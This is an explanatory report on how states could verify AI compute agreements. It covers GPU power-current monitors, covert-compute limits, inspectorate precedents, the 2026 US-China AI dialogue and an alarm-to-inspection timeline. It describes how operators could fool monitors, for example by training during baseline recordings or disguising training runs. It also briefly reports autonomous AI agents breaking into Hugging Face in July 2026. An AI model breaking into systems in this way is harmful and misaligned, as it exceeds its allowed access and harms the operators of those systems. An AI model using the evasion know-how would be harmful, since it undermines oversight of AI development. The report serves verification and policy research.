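A sensor on a power cable provides less information than a network tap but is easier to install. Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) reports a test on one Nvidia H200 chip. He clamped a probe around the cable and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip trained a model, answered requests, sat idle or did other work.

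Earlier studies had used examples to teach software to recognise AI training. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reported 97 per cent accuracy on kinds of model that were not among the examples. But Kimpson notes that such methods can do much worse when training is disguised in an unfamiliar way. In another 2026 study, one such disguise cut detection to 43 per cent.

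Kimpson instead showed his software only the permitted work, which was answering requests and sitting idle, and it flagged anything that looked different. It caught at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second samples that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a separate day of recordings, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

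That false-alarm rate would be far too high for a large site. If 10,000 chips each behaved like Kimpson's:

10,000 × 24 ÷ 8.8 = about 27,000 false alarms a day

A monitor could ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run would disturb thousands of chips at once. Kimpson did not test this, and 8.8 hours is too short to establish the rate precisely. His model was also tiny, with 168 million weights, and none of the disguises was adapted to his detector.

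The recordings of permitted work are the weakest point. If the operator secretly trains a model during these recordings, the monitoring software learns to treat training as normal and can then fail to flag it. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and later run known training on the chip to check whether the monitor detects it. These checks require inspectors on site, even though the sensor needs no access to the operator's software.

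A simpler use of electricity is to estimate the total amount of computation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a perfect power meter could overlook. The energy needed for one operation varies with the data, the number format and the chip's settings, all of which the operator controls. Their measurements on Nvidia A100 chips show how much the answer depends on what else the monitor knows. The last column here assumes that the same shares hold for 10,000 H100s at 10¹⁵ operations a second each:

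| Situation | Hidden work as a share of the machine's capacity | Time to complete 10²⁵ hidden operations |
|---|---|---|
| Power meter alone, with a schedule the team tested | At least 41% | 28 days |
| Power meter plus every extra restriction the team considered | 5.9% | 196 days |

In theory, the meter alone could miss even more, up to 116 per cent of capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because the hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. A meter by itself could therefore miss a forbidden run about as fast as the declared run described at the start of this section.

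The extra restrictions include rerunning the declared work under observed conditions, so the low figure already depends on the kind of access that Shavit's scheme requires. The figure also offers less assurance at a larger site. With 100,000 chips, the same 5.9 per cent would be enough for 10²⁵ operations in about 20 days. A power meter can narrow what inspectors have to explain by other means, but it cannot replace those means.

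### Could this work within five years?

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. Their plan has the same outline as Shavit's. Chips or network devices would produce hashes of what ran, and the parties would check the original data in a neutral data centre that they had built and secured together. Each side would learn whether the other's work followed the rules without seeing the other's data. Inspectors would also have to examine and continuously watch the hardware at every site involved.

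Harack and colleagues designed their plan to work even if developers can split training among small sites and states use AI for their most secret work. They expect much of the progress to come from attached devices, which engineers might build and deploy after as little as several months of focused work. New features inside chips would take several years to design and spread.

The results of 2026 support part of this. Kimpson's monitor worked on real hardware, but only on a single chip. The traffic recorder is still a design, though most of its components are already on the market. Neither has been tested against a government trying to defeat it. The neutral data centre may be the hardest part, since each side would have to send its most valuable models to a building that the other had helped to construct. A system that catches large violations at declared sites seems plausible in five years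 if governments start funding it now. Becoming confident that it could withstand a determined intelligence service would probably take longer, because testing can begin only once the equipment exists.

States that needed an agreement before the technology was ready could make up for some of what was missing by giving inspectors physical access. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors count the chips and install cameras so that nobody can move the chips unnoticed. They could also limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might keep its fast internal links but have an outside connection too slow for large-scale training, though fast enough for sending text to customers. Inspectors could confirm this without seeing any code, so the method would reveal few software secrets. However, the host would have to accept foreign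 inspectors and their cameras in its data centres, and could not use those chips for large training runs.

### Research that needs only a few chips

Perfect accounting for large runs would still leave developers free to look for better algorithms. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, asks how governments could check a ban on such work. He cites an earlier study of the methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Its author found that developers had created about half of them with less than eight H100-equivalents, or about 10²¹ operations:

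10²¹ ÷ (8 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) = about 310,000 seconds, or less than four days

Random inspections are very unlikely to catch an experiment that uses only eight chips. Inspectors who check 63 of 100,000 chips in a month would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of picking any of the eight. A small company could also run the experiment in an office that no monitor knows about.

Scher sees some limits on secret research. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to find out which are worth using. If they take a new method to a large registered cluster, inspectors could notice it by reviewing the training code for unfamiliar techniques. This wouldn't stop the research, but it could keep the results from being used on the largest clusters. Inspection fails if the cheater also has a large secret cluster.

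The paper lists 28 measures, and Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective against secret projects. He estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute meaningfully to such a project, which is few enough to watch. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for informants and their families.

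Scher prefers automated review for organisations that admit to doing related work. Software would read all their code and report only possible violations, which would limit what foreign inspectors learned. But the inspectors would need to be sure that the software was given all the code and that nobody had fooled it. A government could also use the same tools to suppress legitimate research or track its critics, a danger that hardly arises when inspectors count chips.

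These measures would be less useful if AI systems automated the research itself. At present a secret project needs both chips and rare experts, any of whom might reveal it. Scher expects AI systems to do a large share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. A project could then run with chips and very few people, and he considers secret data centres the hardest problem. He is unsure how well states could verify such a ban. His uncertainty is reasonable, because his strongest measures depend on people who may soon be less involved in the research.

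### Gains made after training

A threshold on training also misses gains from giving a finished model more computing time for each problem, and so would several of the methods above. Slow outside connections are meant to allow ordinary use of a model. Kimpson's monitor would probably classify longer answers as the permitted work it was trained to recognise. A recorder on outgoing cables would capture a short answer but not the hours of computation behind it. Inspectors would discover that computation only if they happened to rerun the request.

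To limit what states do with existing models, monitors would need to know what the models are used for. Scher discusses software that checks every request and answer for forbidden research. AI companies already use such software to catch misuse, and adding another forbidden subject would be easy. Proving to a foreign government that the software covers every relevant chip would be much harder, particularly because running a model takes relatively few chips. This monitoring would also intrude more on customers' private conversations than checks on training do.

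The alternative is to let chips run only approved models. This would require proof of which model each chip was running, and experts would have to show that the approved models could not do the forbidden work. Neither can be done reliably yet. Scher compares the idea to copy protection on digital films and music, which has a poor record.

### AI in weapons

Shavit notes that people can train small but dangerous models, such as vision systems for attack drones, without a large cluster. Engineers also take a military model out of the data centre when they install it in a weapon. A drone's owner could load different software within hours of an inspection. To rule this out, inspectors would need lasting access to the electronics of working weapons, which would show an enemy how those weapons find targets and how to mislead them.

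Harack and colleagues rate the prospects for verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons as very limited today and still limited after five years of work. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements that other experts can repeat. AI has no equivalent test to show in advance how a system might cause harm, because researchers cannot yet interpret a model's internals well enough to convince one another.

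Military data centres are more promising to monitor than the weapons themselves. Harack and colleagues suggest studying data centres built in shipping containers, which inspectors could verify and monitor without learning where the armed forces had put them. This might bring military training runs under an agreement, but it would not show which AI model a drone was carrying when it took off.

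## The institutions that mutual transparency needs

A monitor in a data centre can detect that some chips are doing unexpected work. Somebody then has to decide who sees the finding, whether to ask for an explanation and whether to believe it. In arms control, governments have given these jobs to small commissions or large inspectorates, and have sometimes not assigned them at all.

### Who collects the information, and who sees it

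In May 1978 the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, proposed at the United Nations that an international agency should monitor arms agreements by satellite on behalf of all states. A group of experts spent the next few years working out how. The agency would start by analysing other countries' images, then build ground stations to receive data directly, and finally launch its own satellites. The experts put the cost at well under 1 per cent of world military spending. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union supported the plan. They owned nearly all the relevant satellites, and the agency would have ended that advantage.

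Something like the first stage now exists, but only among allies. In the 1990s West European governments opened a satellite centre near Madrid, which now belongs to the European Union. Its analysts work mostly with commercial images and report to European governments, not to the countries they observe.

The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, came closer to the French idea. It let its members, including the United States and Russia, fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory with cameras that could resolve details 30 centimetres across. The observing state gave 72 hours' notice before arriving. The host could inspect the aircraft and sensors, and its officers flew on board. Any other member could buy copies of the pictures, so a small state without satellites could see the same images as the United States or Russia.

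Members of the Open Skies Treaty flew more than 1,500 missions but could not settle their disputes about access. Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad and near its border with two breakaway regions of Georgia. The commission that oversaw the treaty decided by consensus, so it could not overrule Russia. The United States left in 2020, and some American critics said that commercial satellites had made the flights redundant. Russia left in 2021. The treaty remains in force among the other members, but it no longer includes the two states whose rivalry was the reason for it.

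The test-ban organisation in Vienna shares data even more widely, sending recordings from its stations to every member that wants them. After North Korea's 2013 test, it sent out a first automatic analysis in little more than an hour. The IAEA, which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, keeps most of the measurements and camera recordings its inspectors collect at nuclear plants confidential because they include commercial and security secrets. Records from inside a data centre are much more like the IAEA's than like seismic recordings, which reveal little about the host country.

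### Who can demand a visit

The IAEA routinely visits declared plants. In states that have accepted the stronger rules of the Additional Protocol, it can also visit other places at 24 hours' notice. For anything beyond this, it can ask for a special inspection. In 1992 its inspectors found that North Korea's plutonium samples did not match the country's account of how much it had made. In a closed session the following February, the United States showed the agency's board satellite photographs of two suspected waste sites at Yongbyon. The board backed a special inspection, but North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency has not formally demanded a special inspection from any state since.

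A council's voting rules can matter as much as the inspectors' powers. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless at least 31 of the 41 members of the executive council vote to stop it within 12 hours. Under the nuclear test-ban treaty, which is not yet in force, an inspection would need the votes of at least 30 of the 51 council members within 96 hours. If every member abstained, a chemical inspection would therefore go ahead but a nuclear one would not.

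The chemical convention also sets deadlines for almost every later step. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice of the team's arrival and then has up to 108 hours to let it inside the site. The team can stay for 84 hours and owes a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning. Leaving out travel home:

12 + 108 + 84 + 72 = 276 hours, or 11.5 days

The final report is due 30 days after the inspection. These deadlines are untested because no member has ever requested a challenge inspection. Governments have preferred to raise suspicions privately, perhaps because the accuser would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing.

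### Who decides what the evidence means

The table gives rounded figures for the mid-2020s.

| Body | Annual budget | Staff | What it can conclude on its own authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet and US-Russian treaty commissions | None of their own | Delegations from both sides | Nothing unless both governments agree |
| IAEA | Over €400 million, about €160 million of it for inspections and related work | About 2,500 | Staff report what they can and cannot verify, and a board of 35 governments decides whether a state has broken its obligations |
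| Chemical weapons organisation | About €80 million | About 500 | Staff can find that someone used a chemical weapon and, in Syria, who did, but governments decide what follows |
| Test-ban organisation | About $130 million | About 300 | When and where an event happened and how strong it was, but not whether it broke the treaty |

The bilateral commissions have the least formal power, yet the first of them worked well in the 1970s. The Standing Consultative Commission, created under SALT I, met in private, so officials could correct a practice without admitting a violation. But such a commission works only if both sides want an answer. After the United States accused Russia in 2014 of violating the INF treaty, that treaty's commission did not meet until late 2016. The session was its first in 13 years and resolved nothing. In November 2022, Russia called off a session of New START's commission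 days before it was due to open in Cairo.

The staff of an international agency can reach a conclusion that the accused state rejects. In May 2011 the IAEA reported that the building Israel had bombed at Al Kibar, in Syria, was "very likely" a reactor. It had found uranium particles at the site, studied satellite images and heard Syria's explanations. The wording is a good model because the agency stated its degree of confidence instead of waiting for proof, though the report came nearly four years after the bombing.

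Governments sometimes disagree about whether a treaty's staff should have the power to name those responsible for violations. UN and chemical weapons investigators jointly identified those responsible for attacks in Syria until Russia vetoed an extension of their mandate in 2017. The following year, the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 to give the job to the convention's own staff. Russia opposed the change but had no veto there.

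### Who pays, and who responds

Inspectorates need money from the states they inspect. Members of the chemical and test-ban organisations pay roughly in proportion to their UN dues, so the United States owes about 22 per cent and China about 20 per cent. An AI inspectorate funded this way would get about two-fifths of its income from the two states it most needed to inspect, and either could weaken it by paying late.

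The amounts would be small for them. An earlier estimate suggested that about 230 inspectors could watch the world's large training runs, and roughly twice as many may be needed for today's stock of chips. The IAEA spends about €160 million on safeguards and had about 280 active inspectors in 2021, or roughly €570,000 for each inspector, including laboratories, equipment and analysts. At that rate:

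460 × €570,000 = about €260 million a year

This estimate leaves out the cost of the devices in the data centres and assumes that checking chips costs as much per inspector as checking uranium. It is still less than the price of many individual data centres.

None of these bodies can punish a large state. The IAEA's board can report a violation to the UN Security Council, which was slow to act on Iran. An exile group revealed Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. In September 2005 the board found that Iran had broken its obligations, and the Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006, 52 months after the plant became public. The board reported a violation by Syria in 2011, and the Council did nothing.

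A violation by the United States or China would go to the UN Security Council, where the accused state has a veto. The response would therefore have to come from the other government, as it did under SALT. That government could cancel its own promise, resume the activity it had given up or restrict trade. An inspectorate could help by making the facts harder to deny.

### What public images cannot do

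Commercial satellite images make some secret evidence unnecessary, but they don't settle disputes. In July 2014 a missile shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine. Four days later the Russian defence ministry published satellite pictures and said they showed Ukrainian missile launchers in the area that week. Bellingcat, a group of independent investigators, compared the pictures with commercial images, found that vegetation and other details on the ground did not match, and concluded that the dates were false. Russia did not withdraw its claim, and nobody had the job of ruling on it.

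The Dutch court that later tried four men over the crash asked the United States for its satellite images of the missile launch. The US government refused to release them, though it had provided a written summary, so outsiders had to take the American conclusion on trust.

Fakes are becoming easier to make too. In 2017 the Russian defence ministry published a picture that it said showed American forces protecting Islamic State fighters, but the picture came from a video game. That fake was easy to catch, but image-generating software can now produce a convincing aerial view of a place that doesn't exist. The Open Skies rules guarded against fakes by putting both sides' officers on the aircraft and giving both sides the same recording. When a company takes an image, no one from the country being photographed is there as a witness, and the company may stop selling its images, as happened during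 the war with Iran.

An AI agreement needs an agreed record even more. The public can photograph a data centre's cooling towers, but the evidence about a training run would consist of power readings, hashes and samples of rerun calculations, which outsiders cannot check by looking.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and China launched an official AI dialogue at their Beijing summit in May 2026. China published no details of the dialogue's scope. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would aim to keep powerful models from non-state actors, according to *China US launch AI dialogue*. In September he proposed that the two governments also notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security.

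Donald Trump and Xi Jinping took up the idea in Washington later that month. According to the White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the countries established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. The Chinese statement added that AI must remain under human control.

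Neither commitment limits what either country may build. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that they include no verification or enforcement, and argues that they should count as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce misunderstanding. On the limits of this cooperation, Trump told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

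Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes him as saying that this would not affect the competition for AI supremacy. Frudd's (2026) *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails".

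The understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account is vaguer than Bessent's. Xinhua reported that Xi said the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. The same article raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

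It would be very hard to monitor. A human decision leaves no trace that a satellite could photograph, and a state could comply with the wording by having an officer approve whatever the software recommends. Both governments may still mean what they say. In 2024 Xi and Joe Biden made a similar statement about the decision to use nuclear weapons, which also included no way to check compliance.

### What the incident channel still lacks

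The channel could become a useful institution if the governments staff it properly. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow, where officers on duty day and night exchanged messages in agreed formats. The centres later carried New START's notifications. A telephone line alone is less useful because either side can decline a call, as China's defence minister did when his American counterpart tried to reach him in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

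A government also has to know about an incident before it can report one. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought a likely trigger for a report would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into computers in either country. In July 2026, for example, hundreds of agents built on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

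According to Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. In September several large American companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House, but it sets no deadline for reports and does not require them to go to a regulator. The main federal centre for testing AI has $15 million a year, while its British counterpart has almost $90 million. China's government has more power over its companies, but it has divided responsibility among several ministries and agencies and has no central body like the American or British one.

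An incident channel carries news after something has gone wrong, whereas an agreement on declared training runs would require governments to exchange messages before a run starts. The same duty officers could handle both, but the 1988 agreement on announcing missile launches is a closer precedent for the advance messages.

### Proposals from Chinese and American researchers

Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that organises international discussions on AI safety, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that included Chinese and Western researchers. The paper begins with the problem that a goal such as "safe AI" is too vague to check. Governments first have to turn it into concrete claims that someone can check, such as "this company tested the model for the ability to design pathogens before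 releasing it" or "this run used less than 10²⁵ operations".

The paper discusses three complementary approaches to verification, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. These terms suggest that the first would rely on auditors, the second on zero-knowledge proofs of calculations, and the third on recorders or chip security features. Someone could deceive an auditor or bypass a recorder with a hidden cable, so it makes sense to use the approaches together.

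Shih and colleagues acknowledge that these mechanisms are at different stages of development. They present the paper as support for dialogue and discuss how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust. Who wrote the paper probably matters as much as the classification. Like the seismologists who worked beside the Soviet test site, these researchers can explore what might be acceptable before their governments commit to anything. They still need officials and companies to test the ideas with.

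Other Chinese researchers have made compatible suggestions. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, for example, recommends tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and tests that third parties can repeat. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) favours a lighter arrangement, in which the countries share some methods for detecting dangerous capabilities but continue their safety work separately. The Institute for Progress would use the official dialogue to prepare verification measures. This may be the most practical next step, because the dialogue already exists and preparation commits neither side to a limit.

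Proposals for an inspectorate go much further. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that relies on verification because its members would not trust each other. *Verification of frontier AI* (2025), a brief from a UN advisory board, warns that self-reporting by companies is no substitute for external oversight. Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) that governments can constrain the development of advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. But Wasil and colleagues list the hardest institutional questions as still open, including what powers an international body should have, how it should divide them among countries and how it should respond to violations.

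The IAEA already inspects civilian nuclear facilities in China alongside two national bodies within Party-led ministries, and *Local detours on a narrow path* suggests this as a precedent for AI. The precedent is encouraging but limited, because China, as a recognised nuclear-armed state, chooses which facilities to offer for inspection and has not let the agency search for things it would rather hide. The same is true of the United States.

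### Letters and evaluators from the companies

In a letter on 28 July 2026, prominent people from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing the automation of AI research. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* links this request to the monitoring methods in the previous section, which would let the US and China slow down together. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues describe the letter as employees asking governments to pace development. They support preparing for this but aren't sure that pacing would do more good than harm.

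In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing third-party evaluators inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to doing so on its own. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would match the commitment. These evaluators could notice an unreported run or a skipped test that no satellite would reveal.

The Chinese government would have little reason to rely on evaluators chosen by American companies, even if the evaluators were honest. Evaluators would help more if both governments agreed on who would do the work and what they could report abroad. Even competitors under the same laws find such arrangements difficult. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, but a plan to stress-test each other's public models in 2026 failed after coming close to agreement, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue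 on AI*.

### Objections to being inspected

Trump objects that the United States is ahead. An inspector who learns how American companies train their models could help China catch up, which is an example of the transparency-security trade-off. Chinese commentators fear instead that safety talks could become another way to contain China's technology. *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports such a warning from an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. American export controls make that fear reasonable. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

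An inspectorate could reduce both fears by applying the same rules to both countries. Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, told Lianhe Zaobao in *既要防失控又不愿落后 中美AI安全治理各走各路？* that rules should depend on what a model can do, not on which country built it, and that both sides should accept independent checks. This would not satisfy an American president whose goal is to protect the lead itself.

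Companies have their own secrets and worry about rules that favour their competitors. Fist and colleagues warn against creating a regulator that could concentrate power in a few firms. An article in Lawfare suggests that a company could protect its secrets by running agreed code on its private data and showing only the result. As with the warhead detectors, both sides would first have to trust the equipment.

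### From alarm to decision in seven days

Suppose that, under Daley's agreement on declared training runs, one of the two countries (the host) has registered a data centre with 10,000 H100s as serving customers. Somebody there secretly starts a forbidden training run of 10²⁵ operations, which will take 29 days. After five days, the power sensors and traffic recorders indicate training.

The chemical convention's timetable would produce a preliminary report after 11.5 days, on day 16.5, when the run was more than half finished. The final report would come after the run had ended. The test-ban treaty gives inspectors up to six days to arrive and 25 days for the first stage of their work, which would be too slow. An AI agreement would need tighter deadlines, such as these:

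| Hours after the alarm | Who acts | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Joint monitoring centre | Sends both governments the same alarm |
| 12 | Host government | Confirms that the operator has preserved its records and saved weights |
| 24 | Host government | Explains the activity or declares the run late |
| 36 | Technical panel | Decides whether the explanation fits the data and, if not, orders the operator to pause the chips |
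| 48 | Rival government | Requests a visit or drops the matter |
| 72 | Inspectors | Enter the data centre under managed access |
| 144 | Inspectors | Finish counting chips and rerunning a sample of the work |
| 156 | Technical panel | Reports that the work was permitted, that it was an undeclared run, or that the evidence is unclear |
| 168 | Both governments | Decide separately how to respond |

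The pause matters more than the speed of the inspectors. By hour 36 the run has used 6.5 of its 29 days, or about 22 per cent of the planned computation. Without a pause it would have reached 41 per cent by the time the governments decided. An operator can save a model's weights and resume later, so an innocent company would lose time but not its work. Assume that an idle H100 costs $2 an hour. The pause lasts from hour 36 to hour 168:

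10,000 chips × 132 hours × $2 = about $2.6 million

Governments could afford to compensate a company for one such pause, but if false alarms caused one every month, the data centre would be idle for 66 days a year. A rival might also raise alarms to slow a competitor down. The agreement could limit each side to a few pauses a year, as Open Skies limited flights, and make a government that abused the procedure pay for the pauses it caused.

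Inspectors could only meet these deadlines if they were already in the country, like the American team at Votkinsk. The rerunning is feasible if the sample is small. Repeating 4 per cent of 6.5 days' work on a neutral cluster with a tenth as many chips would take 2.6 days:

6.5 × 0.04 × 10 = 2.6 days

The panel is the most fragile part. If each government appoints half its members, they may split along national lines and be able to conclude only that the evidence is unclear. Neutral experts could break the tie, but both governments would have to accept them before any dispute arose. The agreement should also specify what happens after an unclear finding. Under one workable rule, the chips would stay paused until the host provided more evidence. If it had not done so by a fixed deadline, the rival could treat the activity as a violation.

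Larger sites leave too little time even for this. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could finish the same run in about 2.9 days. If the alarm came after one day and the pause came 36 hours later, the run would already be 86 per cent complete. At such sites, either the pause would have to be automatic or the chips would have to be blocked from large-scale training until both governments had acknowledged a declaration.

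Once the panel has reported, the response should fit the violation, as it did when the Soviet Union was late in dismantling its old silos. If a company failed to file a declaration, it might face extra inspections and a domestic fine. If the host government had ordered the run, the other side could demand that the weights be deleted, though it could never be certain that no copy remained. It could also suspend its own promise and start a run it had been holding back, within the hour if its chips and data were ready.
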